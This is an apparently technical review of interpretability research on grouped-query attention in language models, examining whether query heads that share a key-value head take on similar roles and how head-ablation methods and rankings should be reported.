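Query heads that share a key with a good induction head might use it for quite different purposes, or they might all do roughly what the induction head does. If heads in a group usually behaved alike, Llama-3.1-8B would in effect have 256 functionally distinct heads rather than 1,024, and its 50 most important heads might come from only about a dozen groups. It would then make more sense to score, remove and describe whole KV groups, and findings about single heads in MHA models would have no clear counterpart in GQA models.

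### What would make the group the natural unit

If all the heads in a group had the same attention pattern, they would amount to a single head, and a researcher could treat them as one. But two heads can both count as retrieval heads, because they fetch items from far back in the text, while attending to different items at any given moment. Finding one would then be a good hint about where to look for the other, but a researcher would still need to study both.

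Training could lead heads in the same group to do related jobs, because any feature that one head uses in the shared key is already available to the others. It could also make their jobs differ, because a head that copies another's attention pattern is wasted. The algebra doesn't show which effect is larger.

Researchers trying to shrink the KV cache often treat the group as a unit because of how memory is freed, regardless of whether its heads behave alike. As *PeekKV* (2026) points out, a token's cache memory is freed only when every query head in the group discards the token. *Autonomy-of-Heads* (2026) therefore averages a score over the query heads in each group and labels the whole group either "retrieval" or "streaming" (attending only to a recent window). All the heads in a group get the same label by construction, so using these labels as evidence that the heads behave alike would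 be circular.

In *Full Attention Strikes Back*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) classify individual query heads as retrieval or local. They measure computation per query head and memory per KV head, where a token stays in memory if any of the query heads keeps it. In one layer of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, on a text of about 64,000 tokens, the query heads skipped 88.7% of the tokens on average and the KV heads could drop 85.2%. The two figures would be equal if the heads in each group kept exactly the same tokens. They are close mostly because the method makes 85% of the model's heads local, and every local head keeps the same 8,192 recent tokens, an eighth of the text. The closeness is therefore weak evidence that heads in a group do the same job.

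### Similar outputs in converted vision models

The direct evidence that heads in a group are alike is older and comes from image classifiers. *Beyond Uniform Query Distribution* (Khan, Khaquan and colleagues, 2024) compared the outputs of attention heads in vision transformers. In the MHA models, no head's output stood out as similar to another head's. In the GQA models, outputs within a group were highly similar, and a head could even be more similar to others in its group than to itself. Khan and colleagues call this an intra-group similarity bias and suspect it is one reason GQA was less accurate than MHA in their tests.

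The claim that a head is less similar to itself is odd, because any vector scores the maximum of 1 against itself under cosine similarity, the usual measure. The paper must have used a different measure, but it presents the result as heat maps without defining the measure or quantifying the effect.

There is also a reason to expect similar outputs within a group whatever its heads are doing, at least if the comparison takes the outputs before the output matrices. Suppose the values of all tokens have a common part $m$, so that $v_j = m + d_j$. Attention weights add up to 1, so head $h$ produces

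$$\sum_j A^h_{ij}\, v_j = m + \sum_j A^h_{ij}\, d_j .$$

The output of every head in the group includes all of $m$, wherever the head attends. If $m$ and the $d_j$ all have the same length and are perpendicular to one another, two heads that each attend to a single, different token still have outputs with a cosine similarity of 0.5. In MHA, each head has its own value matrix with its own arbitrary coordinates, so two heads' outputs can look very different even when the heads do the same job. Heat maps like these could therefore arise even if the heads' jobs were equally similar with and without shared values. A fairer comparison would use what each head adds to the residual stream, after its own output matrix.

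Khan and colleagues made their GQA models by converting finished MHA models by averaging, as Ainslie and colleagues did, then training the result for one pass over 1.3 million images. In their main experiments each group had two heads. The conversion made the models much less accurate. After fine-tuning on a set of small images with 200 classes, the largest model reached 92.6% accuracy with MHA and 67.7% with GQA. Heads in such a model may be alike simply because they haven't had time to become different again.

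Khan and colleagues also tried to remove the similarity by subtracting random noise from each group's output. This reduced the similarity, but accuracy fell below that of plain GQA in all twelve main comparisons. Because the noise also destroyed other structure in the outputs, the result isn't strong evidence against their suspicion, but it doesn't support it either.

Some conversion methods deliberately group similar heads. *Align Attention Heads Before Merging Them* (2024) measures the similarity of every pair of heads in an MHA model, then swaps heads between groups at random and keeps the swaps that raise the total similarity within groups. The heads in each group are therefore similar before they start sharing keys and values. To learn what sharing itself does, it's better to look at language models that used GQA throughout training, or at least to know how a model's heads were grouped.

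### Counting retrieval heads by group

*Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) provides more relevant evidence, although it is mainly about rotary position embeddings. It covers four open language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Llama-2-7B and OLMo-2-7B use MHA, while Llama-3.1-8B uses GQA with groups of 4 and Qwen2.5-7B uses GQA with groups of 7.

GQA models form retrieval heads in similar proportions to MHA models. To find these heads, Bayram hid a sentence with a random five-character passphrase in book text of 1,024 to 8,192 tokens and asked the model for the passphrase. Each head was scored by how often its strongest attention, at the position where the answer begins, fell on the hidden sentence. Heads with an average score above 0.1 counted as retrieval heads. Llama-2 has 42 of them, Llama-3.1 has 47, Qwen has 59 and OLMo-2 has 87. The share of all heads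 ranges from 4.1% in Llama-2 to 8.5% in OLMo-2, which both use MHA, and the two GQA models fall in between.

Bayram then checked whether shared keys might cause all the heads in a group to be detected as retrieval heads together, inflating the counts. A separate detection run found 58 retrieval heads in Qwen and 51 in Llama-3.1. Groups with at least one retrieval head had an average of 2.15 out of 7 in Qwen and 1.46 out of 4 in Llama-3.1. Only one group in each model, under 4% of those groups, consisted entirely of retrieval heads. Bayram concludes that retrieval heads are spread across groups rather than clustered within them.

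An average of 2.15 out of 7 sounds low, but it needs a comparison with chance. If $n$ retrieval heads fall at random among $N$ groups of $r$ heads, the expected number of active groups is

$$N\left(1 - \binom{Nr-r}{n}\Big/\binom{Nr}{n}\right),$$

where the fraction is the probability that a given group gets none of them.

| Model | KV groups | Retrieval heads | Active groups by chance | Active groups found | Heads per active group by chance | Heads per active group found |
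|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 112 | 58 | 46.7 | 27 | 1.24 | 2.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 256 | 51 | 47.4 | 35 | 1.08 | 1.46 |

Retrieval heads are so rare that random scatter would leave most of them alone in their groups. In both models, they occupy far fewer groups than random scatter would produce. The standard deviation of the number of occupied groups under random scatter is only about 2.4 for Qwen and 1.7 for Llama-3.1, so chance can't explain the gap. Even the single full group in each model is surprising, because random scatter would produce an average of only about 0.001 full groups in Llama-3.1 and about 0.000001 in Qwen.

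Bayram's conclusion is too strong, because the retrieval heads do cluster, but a narrower version of it holds. Almost no group has every head pass the test, and in an average active group in Qwen nearly five of the seven heads fail it, so labelling the whole group "retrieval" would mislabel most of its heads. On these counts the query head is still the better unit of analysis, though a head's group gives some information about what the head is likely to do.

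### Layers can produce the same clustering

The chance calculation assumes that a retrieval head is equally likely to be anywhere in the model. If retrieval heads are concentrated in certain layers, they will share groups more often than it predicts, even if sharing keys has no effect on them.

This could account for most of the clustering. If all 58 of Qwen's retrieval heads were in eight of its 28 layers and fell at random within those, the expected number per active group would be 2.06, close to the 2.15 that Bayram found. For Llama-3.1, confining the retrieval heads to six of its 32 layers would give 1.49 and seven would give 1.41, compared with the observed 1.46. Qwen's full group is harder to explain this way. Even in the eight-layer case, the expected number of full groups of seven is only about 0.002, so either one layer is packed with retrieval heads or heads in the same group do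 tend to be retrieval heads together.

Tan and colleagues mapped this kind of crowding in another GQA model, Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28 layers of 16 query heads, using a causal test instead of attention scores. They changed the hidden item in a text, ran the model on the changed text, and inserted one head's output from that run into a run on the original text. They counted a head as critical if this moved the model's preference for the right answer by at least 1% of the difference in that preference between the two texts. Of the 448 heads, 29 were critical, and 407 had an effect less than half the 1% threshold.

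Tan and colleagues correctly emphasise that retrieval depends on scattered heads and not on whole layers. But the layers they list as mixing critical and replaceable heads are 19 to 27, the last nine in the model, so retrieval may still favour one part of the network.

The map isn't broken down by KV group, though that would be easy to do. In Qwen3-1.7B, two query heads share each KV head, so one could count the pairs in which both heads are critical. If the critical heads were scattered at random over the whole model, there would be about one such pair. If they were scattered at random over the last nine layers, there would be about three. Many more than three would suggest that sharing matters.

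For any of these models, shuffling the labels within each layer can separate the two explanations. Each shuffle keeps the number of retrieval heads in every layer fixed and reassigns the labels at random among that layer's query heads. The active groups are counted after each of several thousand shuffles. If the real model has about as many active groups as the shuffled ones, crowded layers explain the clustering. If it has clearly fewer, heads that share keys and values are more likely to have the same role than other heads in the same layer.

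Bayram used a within-layer shuffle with 10,000 repeats, but to test whether retrieval heads have larger query weights than other heads. In Llama-2, treating all 1,024 heads as independent gave a probability of 0.000007 of seeing such a difference by chance. Shuffling within layers raised that probability to 0.43. Ignoring layers can evidently produce a misleadingly strong result, so the group counts need a within-layer shuffle too. Logit-Contribution Scoring, a different method of finding important heads, gives a spread over groups that is already near chance, which is another reason to doubt that sharing has a large effect.

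### Removing the heads, and finding them again

A detector based on attention can pick out heads that attend to the right place without contributing to the answer. Bayram therefore set the outputs of all the detected retrieval heads to zero and asked the model for the passphrase again, in texts of up to 4,096 tokens.

| Model | Heads removed | Accuracy before | Without retrieval heads | Without as many random other heads |
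|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B (MHA) | 87 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (GQA) | 58 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 |

The detected heads clearly matter in both models, but Qwen still found the passphrase more than half the time without them. The other query heads in their groups may have taken over. Zeroing a query head's output leaves the group's keys and values intact, so the other query heads in the group keep working. By the counts above, Qwen's 27 active groups contain 189 query heads, and 131 of them remained after the removal.

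The experiment can't show this because it compares one GQA model with one MHA model, and the two also differ in training data, rotary settings and how many heads Bayram removed. The random removals don't help much either, since only about 10 of those 58 heads would be expected to belong to active groups. A better control would remove only the group-mates that the detector did not flag, then remove them together with the retrieval heads. If the first removal did nothing and the second ended retrieval, the group-mates would be acting as backups. To link this to sharing, one would also need to remove the same number of heads from *other* groups in the same layers.

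A simpler explanation for the 0.58 is that the detector missed some of Qwen's retrieval heads. Bayram compared the detector with a stricter one, which measures how much the answer's tokens attend to the hidden sentence. Of the heads on either detector's list, only 47% were on both in OLMo-2 and only 22% in Qwen, or about 21 shared heads for two lists of 58. In a later comparison on Qwen, the overlap was just 14%.

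Both lists still contain heads that Qwen needs for retrieval. Bayram took half of the heads on each list and, in each head, zeroed the 16 of 128 dimensions that rotary embeddings rotate most slowly. This nearly ended retrieval when the heads came from the original detector's list, and ended it when they came from the stricter detector's list. In the main version of the experiment, which used the original detector's top 30 heads, accuracy fell to 0.31, while zeroing 16 random dimensions did almost no harm. This fits the role of the slow dimensions in matching distant tokens. It also suggests how sharing could cause clustering. Once a group's key has useful content in its slow dimensions, several query heads can use it for retrieval. That is a guess, and the shuffle within layers would be a good first test.

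The small overlap also makes the group counts less certain. They come from the original detector, and the stricter detector's list, which shares only a little over a third of its heads with the original list, could be spread over the groups quite differently. Comparing the two lists by group as well as by head would be useful. If the detectors tend to pick different heads from the same groups, the group would be the more reliable label, even though its members aren't interchangeable. If they pick different groups too, the disagreement is about where retrieval happens at all, and grouping doesn't help. Bayram's analysis of shared keys doesn't go beyond the counts. It is also one researcher's work, and nobody else has reproduced it, although the code is public.

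### When a whole layer shares

Multi-head latent attention (MLA) takes sharing further in one respect, because all the heads in a layer depend on one compressed vector per token. But each head derives its own keys and values from that vector, which gives the heads more freedom than a shared key does. If sharing makes heads take on similar jobs, whole layers of an MLA model might specialise.

In *Through the Bottleneck*, S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026) trained an MLA model with 114 million parameters, 24 layers and 8 heads per layer, and classified all 192 heads by their attention. All five induction heads they found were in layer 12. They suggest this is because an induction head needs keys and values that work together, and MLA derives both from the same compressed vector.

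The explanation isn't convincing as it stands. Each layer has its own compressed vector, so induction heads in two different layers could each use their own layer's vector. A shortage of space doesn't explain the finding either, because S and colleagues estimate that the model uses on average only about 59 of the vector's 128 dimensions. The finding may still be real, but if this explanation is wrong, it's unclear what the finding has to do with sharing.

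The measurements are also limited. S and colleagues scored the heads on 50 passages from simple children's stories, each 64 tokens long, rather than on repeated random tokens. The five induction heads scored only 0.19 to 0.25, while the best previous-token head scored 0.97. Such short passages contain few repeated patterns to continue, so the text may partly explain the low scores, and the test may have missed induction heads in other layers.

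Most importantly, S and colleagues had no MHA model for comparison. They contrast their result with the induction heads that Olsson and colleagues found in several layers of MHA models, but those models had different sizes and training data. S and colleagues acknowledge this, and that they trained only one model from one random starting point. The induction heads of an MHA model of the same size, trained on the same stories, might also have been in one layer. A proper test would be to train MHA, GQA and MLA versions on the same data, each from several starting points, and score them all on repeated random tokens. The GQA versions would also show whether induction heads cluster by KV group. We can't infer that from Bayram's counts, since retrieval heads need not be induction heads.

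## Ranking heads by importance when several share a key-value head

Bayram's ablations set the outputs of individual query heads to zero and left their groups' keys and values in place. Another researcher could ablate the same head of Qwen2.5-7B by zeroing its values, but this would also remove the six other query heads that share them. In an MHA model both methods remove only one head, so earlier researchers had little reason to specify which one they used. With GQA, the choice can change both the ranking of the heads and the number of ablations needed to break a task.

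### Five places to intervene

A researcher can intervene on a head's query, attention pattern, output (the weighted average of the values, before the output matrix), key or value. In GQA, all $r$ query heads in a group share the same key and value.

| Quantity set to zero | Query heads affected | What those heads still do |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 1 | Attends equally to all visible tokens and writes their average value |
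| Attention pattern | 1 | Nothing |
| Head output | 1 | Nothing |
| Shared key | $r$ | Each attends equally to all visible tokens and writes their average value |
| Shared value | $r$ | Nothing |

Zeroing a query doesn't silence a head. All its scores become 0, so the softmax gives the $i+1$ visible tokens equal weight, and the head still adds

$$W_O^h \,\frac{1}{i+1}\sum_{j \le i} v_j$$

to the residual stream. An induction head treated this way can no longer find the earlier occurrence of the current token, but it still slightly raises the logits of whatever tokens the text contains. Zeroing the shared key does this to all $r$ heads at once, which in effect reduces them to a single head.

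Edits to weights have the same asymmetry. Deleting a query weight affects one query head, while deleting a key weight affects every head in the group. *QK-WANDA* (Ilin and Richtárik, 2026) calculates how much deleting a single weight changes the products of queries and keys. For a key weight, the calculation therefore sums over all the group's queries, and the result can be high because of one head or several.

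The same line of code can remove one query head or a whole group, depending on a software setting. TransformerLens (2026) is an open-source library for reading and changing a model's internal numbers while it runs. By default, its file *grouped_query_attention.py* exposes one set of values per KV head and copies them for the query heads afterwards. An option makes the copies first, so that each query head has its own set. In Llama-3.1-8B, where four query heads share each KV head, zeroing entry 3 of the values removes query heads 12 to 15 by default, but only query head 3 with the option on. The head outputs have one entry per query head under either setting.

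Scores computed without ablation can have the same problem. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) re-implements an earlier method for tracing biased answers to single heads. The earlier method's formula could refer to either a head's value or its output. If it uses the value, Qwen2.5-7B would have only 4 different scores per layer, one for each KV head, instead of 28. Counting the distinct scores in a layer is a quick way to check any published ranking for this problem.

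### One group, two rankings

In a hypothetical model that answers 60% of questions correctly, query heads A to D form one group. Zeroing their outputs one at a time lowers accuracy by 40, 5, 5 and 0 percentage points, respectively. Zeroing head E, in a different group, lowers it by the remaining 10 points, while zeroing any other head in E's group has no effect. We assume that the effects are additive.

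| Head | Effect of zeroing its output | Effect of zeroing its shared value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| D | 0 | 0.50 |
| E (other group) | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Zeroing the shared value gives all four heads of the first group the same score, 0.50. Head E drops from second place to fifth, behind D, which contributes nothing. The score also doesn't show how much each of the four heads contributes. Splitting it equally would give each head 0.125, which is wrong for all four.

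Researchers often describe how concentrated a circuit is by counting the ablations needed to do a certain amount of damage, such as 80%. Zeroing the shared value is one ablation, and it lowers accuracy from 0.60 to 0.10, a fall of 83%. Zeroing head outputs takes two ablations, of heads A and E, to do the same. The circuit looks more concentrated with the first method, although that method removed four heads instead of two.

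Ablating a whole group can still be useful, because the effects of removing individual heads often don't add up. Heads can substitute for one another, as most of the second-layer heads did in Singh and colleagues' small model. If two query heads in a group can each do a task alone, removing either one changes nothing, but removing their shared value stops the model from doing the task. Only the group ablation shows that the heads matter. However, its result measures the effect of the KV head, so it is a mistake to assign it to each query head individually.

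### The case for simpler circuits in grouped models

This distinction matters for a claim about GQA. Researchers usually expect circuits to become harder to isolate as models grow. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) argues that the difficulty depends more on the type of attention than on model size, and that large GQA models may be much easier to study than people assume, because their circuits are concentrated in very few heads and stay in the same place.

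The evidence comes from three Pythia models, which use MHA, and three Qwen2.5 models, which use GQA. Venkatesh tested them on three tasks:

- Name-tracking, also called indirect object identification, gives the model an unfinished sentence with two names. After "When Mary and John got to the shop, John handed a mango to", for instance, the next word should be *Mary*. The measure is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one.
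- The induction task uses 200 random sequences in which a pair A B appears and A comes up again at the end. The measure is the loss on B.
- Factual recall uses 493 facts with one-token answers, such as the capital of France.

On each task, Venkatesh removed heads one after another, starting with the most important, and counted how many removals it took to cause 80% damage. The last column below covers only facts that all three models in a family can recall.

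| Model | Attention | Name-tracking | Induction | Shared facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | MHA | 5 | can't do the task | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | MHA | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | MHA | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | GQA | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GQA | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GQA | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The differences are mostly large and go the same way on every task. On induction, Qwen2.5-7B breaks after 6 ablations, while Pythia-1.4B needs 22 although it is only a fifth of the size. The induction task involves no meaning, so this result can't depend on how well a model understands sentences. On name-tracking, removing only the top Qwen head cuts the logit difference by 90% to 175%, where anything above 100% means that the wrong name now has the higher logit. The top Pythia heads account for roughly 37% to 57%. As a control, Venkatesh removed a random head from a middle layer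 of the Qwen models, which did no damage.

Qwen's circuits also looked more stable. Venkatesh ran the factual task twice for each model, once with all the facts it knew and once with only the shared ones. In Qwen2.5, the same heads and layers ranked highest both times. In Pythia-6.9B, the top head moved from layer 4 to layer 16 and the count rose from 4 to 93. Monitoring a model by watching a circuit requires the circuit to stay in the same heads and layers, so stability could be as useful as concentration.

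Venkatesh attributes all this to shared KV heads. By definition, a single KV head in GQA serves several query heads, so removing it disrupts all of them, while MHA has no such bottleneck. Whether the results also show that fewer *query heads* take part in these tasks depends on what each ablation removed.

### What one ablation removed

Several details in the paper suggest that each ablation in Qwen2.5 zeroed a shared value, which removes 6 query heads in the 1.5B model and 7 in the other two. Venkatesh writes in the appendix that the damage appears as a band in one layer because ablating one KV head ablates a whole row of query heads, and refers to "value zeroing" when discussing the random control. For factual recall in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the results list head 6 of layer 0 as the top head, while the text names KV head 1 of that layer. With six query heads per group, head 6 is the first to use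 KV head 1.

The lists of the five most important name-tracking heads are the best evidence:

| Model | Top five heads | Heads in that KV group |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | layer 23: 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 to 6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | layer 0: 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 6 to 11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | layer 0: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0 to 6 |

The top five heads in each Qwen list are neighbours from a single KV group, while in every Pythia model the top five come from five different layers. Even within one layer, five heads picked at random would share a group in all three Qwen models only about three times in ten million. If all the heads in a group had equal scores, they would produce lists like these, as in the example with heads A to D.

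This is still an inference, because the paper links to no code. The 7B list starts at head 1 instead of head 0, so either the scores in that group weren't exactly equal or the program ordered ties arbitrarily. The most important heads may also really be in one group, but then it would be hard to explain why they are listed in unbroken numerical order.

If each ablation removed a KV head, then $k$ ablations removed at least $r$ query heads (if they all removed the same KV head) and at most $k \times r$ (if each removed a different one). For the induction task, this gives the following ranges.

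| Model | Ablations for 80% damage | Query heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 22 | 22 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 28 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2 | 7 to 14 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6 | 6 to 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 7 to 42 |

The true number depends on whether Venkatesh rescored the heads after each removal. With rescoring, removing a head whose value was already gone would have no further effect, so the procedure would move to another group each time and end near the top of the range. A fixed list would often remove the same KV head several times. Venkatesh calls the procedure greedy but doesn't say which version it was.

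On this reading, only the smallest Qwen model clearly has a more concentrated induction circuit than Pythia. On name-tracking, Pythia is now the more concentrated, because one Qwen ablation removes 6 or 7 query heads, while removing 2 to 5 is enough in Pythia. Most of the gap on shared facts remains, with 6 or 7 heads in Qwen against 50 or more in Pythia.

Counting KV heads instead doesn't restore the advantage on induction, because a GQA model has fewer of them. If the six ablations in Qwen2.5-1.5B hit six different KV heads, they removed 10.7% of the model's 56 KV heads, while the 22 heads in Pythia-1.4B are 5.7% of its 384. For the two largest models, the shares are 5.4% and 2.7%. By this measure, Qwen's induction circuits would be more spread out.

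Venkatesh used TransformerLens, which has an option that gives each query head its own copy of the values. Repeating the Qwen runs with that option could settle the matter without training a model.

### When removing layer 0 breaks everything

In the two larger Qwen models, the top heads for both name-tracking and factual recall are in the first layer (layer 0). Removing all of that layer's attention reduces factual accuracy by 97.2% in the 1.5B model and 92.8% in the 7B model. Venkatesh interprets this as a single bottleneck for factual recall. Venkatesh also gives the same two figures for removing only the top KV head, so one of the descriptions may be a mistake.

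But all later layers depend on what layer 0 does with the tokens, so removing a head there can ruin performance on a task in which layer 0 plays no special part. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) gives an example from a small transformer with four layers of four heads. Before the model has learned its task, removing any single head raises the loss by less than 0.02 nats. Afterward, removing any head in layer 0 raises it by 3.1 to 3.7 nats, which the paper attributes to the heads' role in reading the input tokens. The paper also cautions that zeroing a head creates unfamiliar inputs. These reach every later layer when the head is in layer 0.

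That the sign changed on name-tracking doesn't show that the damage was specific either. In the example sentence, *John* appears twice and *Mary* once, and *John* is also the more recent. A model that had lost most of its abilities but still tended to repeat frequent or recent words would prefer *John*, the wrong answer.

Venkatesh's control shows that zeroing a value somewhere in the middle of the model is harmless. It doesn't show whether the layer-0 ablation would also ruin arithmetic, grammar or ordinary text prediction. A useful control would test the same ablation on tasks like those and also remove the other KV heads of layer 0.

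Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, used a control of this kind in their search for heads. They studied Qwen3-8B and four newer models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 families. Each prompt contains a website's domain name and IP address, and the model has to copy one of them. They zeroed one query head's output at a time and kept a head only if removing it hurt copying more than it hurt three other tasks on average: stating the website's category, explaining what "IP" stands for, and simple arithmetic. This test would tend to exclude heads that the model needs for everything.

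General damage could also explain part of the stability Venkatesh found. If removing a KV head breaks the whole model, it will rank first for any set of facts. The numbers of facts show another weakness in the stability comparison.

| Model | Facts the model knows | Shared facts | Overlap | Ablations, own facts | Ablations, shared facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 91 | 84 | 92% | 135 | 135 |
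| Pythia-1.4B | 265 | 84 | 32% | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 357 | 84 | 24% | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 267 | 230 | 86% | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 299 | 230 | 77% | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 330 | 230 | 70% | 1 | 1 |

The Qwen models were tested on mostly the same facts both times, so similar results are expected. The two larger Pythia models were tested on mostly different facts. Pythia-160M, the only Pythia model with a large overlap, had the same count in both tests. The change in facts could therefore explain the pattern at least as well as GQA. Testing every model on equally different sets of facts would separate the two effects.

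The paper also contradicts itself about Qwen2.5-0.5B. According to one passage, factual recall in this model is centred on layer 4 and takes eight ablations to break. But the results table lists one ablation for both sets of facts, as does another sentence for all three Qwen models. This discrepancy affects Venkatesh's claim of a "phase transition" between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, after which recall depends on a single bottleneck. If the table is right, the number of ablations doesn't change between models. Only the location does, since the smallest model loses only 36.4% of its accuracy when layer 0 is removed. That is weak evidence for a sudden transition, with just one model below the supposed threshold and two above it.

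Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families differ in training data, tokenizer and training method, and that a proper test would need models trained identically apart from GQA. The factual prompts differ too, since Pythia completed sentences and Qwen answered questions. So even a correct count of query heads couldn't show that GQA caused the difference.

### Scoring query heads by what they write

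Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, rank the query heads of GQA models in a way that avoids much of this ambiguity. Their main concern, however, is that the usual search for retrieval heads, which checks whether a head attends to the token the model is copying, doesn't work when the model has to infer the answer. In their running example, a head may attend to "Eiffel Tower" while raising the logit of the answer, "Yuki". On a test that requires such inference, the average score of the best head under the usual method falls from 0.97 to 0.03.

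Logit-Contribution Scoring measures a head's effect on the answer directly. Let $y$ be the correct answer token and $u_y$ its row in the unembedding matrix. What head $h$ takes from position $j$ adds approximately

$$\phi^h_j = A^h_{ij}\; u_y^\top W_O^h\, v_j^{g(h)}$$

to the logit of $y$. If the hidden sentence takes up $n$ of the text's $N$ tokens, the head's score is the average over many answers of

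$$\sum_{j \,\in\, \text{sentence}} \phi^h_j \;-\; \frac{n}{N-n} \sum_{j \,\notin\, \text{sentence}} \phi^h_j .$$

The second term is the average contribution of a stretch of $n$ tokens elsewhere in the text. Subtracting it lowers the score of heads that favour the answer wherever they attend. In an illustration with a 12-token sentence in a 3,000-token text, the sentence contributes 4.7 and an average stretch of that length contributes 0.23.

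The formula suits GQA because $v_j$ is the only term the heads in a group share, so their scores can still differ widely, even in sign.

To check the ranking, Gema and colleagues replaced a head's query with its average over 50 texts, so the query no longer depended on the current text. The other heads in its group kept their own queries and the shared keys and values. The paper's implementation notes instead describe zeroing the query, which has a different effect. A zero query makes the head attend to all available tokens equally, while an average query can still favour certain keys, such as the start token's. Either way, each ablation targets one query head, which still produces an output.

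The benchmark, NoLiMa, hides a sentence in 1,000 to 5,000 tokens of text and asks a question whose wording may not overlap with that sentence. ROUGE-L measures how closely the model's answer matches the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. Qwen3-8B, which has 1,152 query heads in groups of four, scores 0.401 when intact.

| How the heads were chosen | ROUGE-L after ablating 50 heads |
|---|---|
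| Logit-Contribution Scoring | 0.000 |
| Same contrast, using attention weights only | 0.148 |
| Usual retrieval score, from literal copying | 0.292 |
| Usual retrieval score, from NoLiMa | 0.337 |

Ablating random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402 for every number of heads tested. The row for attention weights shows that roughly half of the improvement over the usual score comes from comparing the sentence with the rest of the text, and the other half from measuring what the head writes. Measuring what the head writes doesn't always help. In Gemma-3-27B, ablating 20 heads chosen by attention alone did more damage than ablating 20 chosen with both measures (a score of 0.118 against 0.369). All six models in the study use GQA, and ablating the top 50 heads brought the score close to zero in five of them.

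To test whether removing any heads that contribute to the answer's logit would do the same harm, Gema and colleagues also ablated the 50 heads with the most negative scores, whose contribution comes mainly from outside the hidden sentence. This did no more harm than ablating random heads. With the top heads ablated, the model stayed near its normal accuracy on simple sums and on questions about countries and well-known people, so the ablation hadn't simply broken it. But it did hurt other tasks that depend on a long text. Qwen3-8B fell from 0.55 to 0.08 on questions that combine several paragraphs, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on keeping track of objects in a story.

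These results weaken the idea that GQA reduces circuits to one or two heads. Ablating the top five query heads of Qwen3-8B lowered its score by only a fifth, to 0.321. Bayram removed 58 query heads from Qwen2.5-7B, one of Venkatesh's models, and it still copied a passphrase more than half the time, although this task is different from Venkatesh's.

### The same scores by KV group

In an appendix, Gema and colleagues average the scores within each KV group and find the ten highest-scoring groups in each model. In the Qwen3 models, all ten are in the last quarter of the layers (layers 29 to 34 of 36 in the 8B model), while in some of the other models they are more spread out. The method partly explains the concentration in late layers, because it counts only each head's direct contribution to the logits. A previous-token head would therefore score close to zero.

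They also report that these top groups are spread over the KV heads about as evenly as chance would predict. In Qwen3-8B, the ten groups include six of the eight possible KV head numbers, and random choice would give 5.9 on average. But this count combines the layers, and KV head 3 in layer 29 and KV head 3 in layer 34 share only a number. The even spread therefore isn't evidence against the idea that heads with shared keys tend to do similar jobs. Testing that idea would require checking whether the top *query heads* within a layer fall into fewer groups than chance predicts, and the appendix doesn't include that count.

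Averaging can also hide an important head. Heads A to D have an average effect of 0.125, so a group of four heads with effects of 0.15 each would rank above them, although each head in that group has a much smaller effect than A.

Different methods rank different heads highest, even when they all score individual query heads. Gema and colleagues compared their top ten with a ranking from causal patching, the kind of test that Tan and colleagues used, with the hidden sentence present in one run and missing or scrambled in the other. The two top-ten lists share 2 heads in Qwen3-8B, where about 0.1 would be expected by chance, and 3 in Gemma-3-12B. Most of the heads on each list are therefore missing from the other, as with Bayram's two detectors. Gema and colleagues conclude that their top heads matter as a set and that one shouldn't read the list as a ranking of individually essential heads.

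Kadir and colleagues found much the same with two searches that zero head outputs. One scored each head separately, and the other built up a set by repeatedly adding the head that did the most further damage. Only 3 to 5 of the 20 heads from the first search also appeared in the second, yet zeroing either set did equal damage. If several sets of heads can break a task equally well, a difference between two models' top-ten lists may come from the search rather than the models.

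### What a comparable ranking has to report

Researchers who rank heads should first report where they intervened and how many query heads each ablation changed. Separate labels for query heads and key-value (KV) heads make this easy to see. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026), which studies how Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models track single and multiple entities, indexes query heads and KV heads separately, with one output per query head. Researchers should also report what replaced the ablated quantity (zero, an average or something else) and whether they scored the heads again after each removal.

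Scoring both the individual heads and their shared value is better still, because comparing the scores reveals backup within a group. The individual effects of heads A to D add up to 0.50, the same as the effect of removing their shared value. If the individual effects were all 0 and removing the value still had an effect of 0.50, the other heads would be compensating for the removal of any single head.

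KV groups can be ranked by combining estimates of their query heads' importance. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this while studying how one copy of Qwen3-4B can pass its KV cache to another. The researchers ablated random sets of query heads, fitted an additive estimate of each head's effect, and summed the estimates within each of the model's 288 groups. A sum can't represent backup between heads, so the ranking needed a direct test. They provided one by keeping selected groups and zeroing the keys and values of all the others. When the receiving copy had also seen the maths question, keeping the 50 top-ranked groups gave 87.6% accuracy, against 60.5% for 50 random groups. With only 10 groups, the top-ranked ones did no better than random ones.

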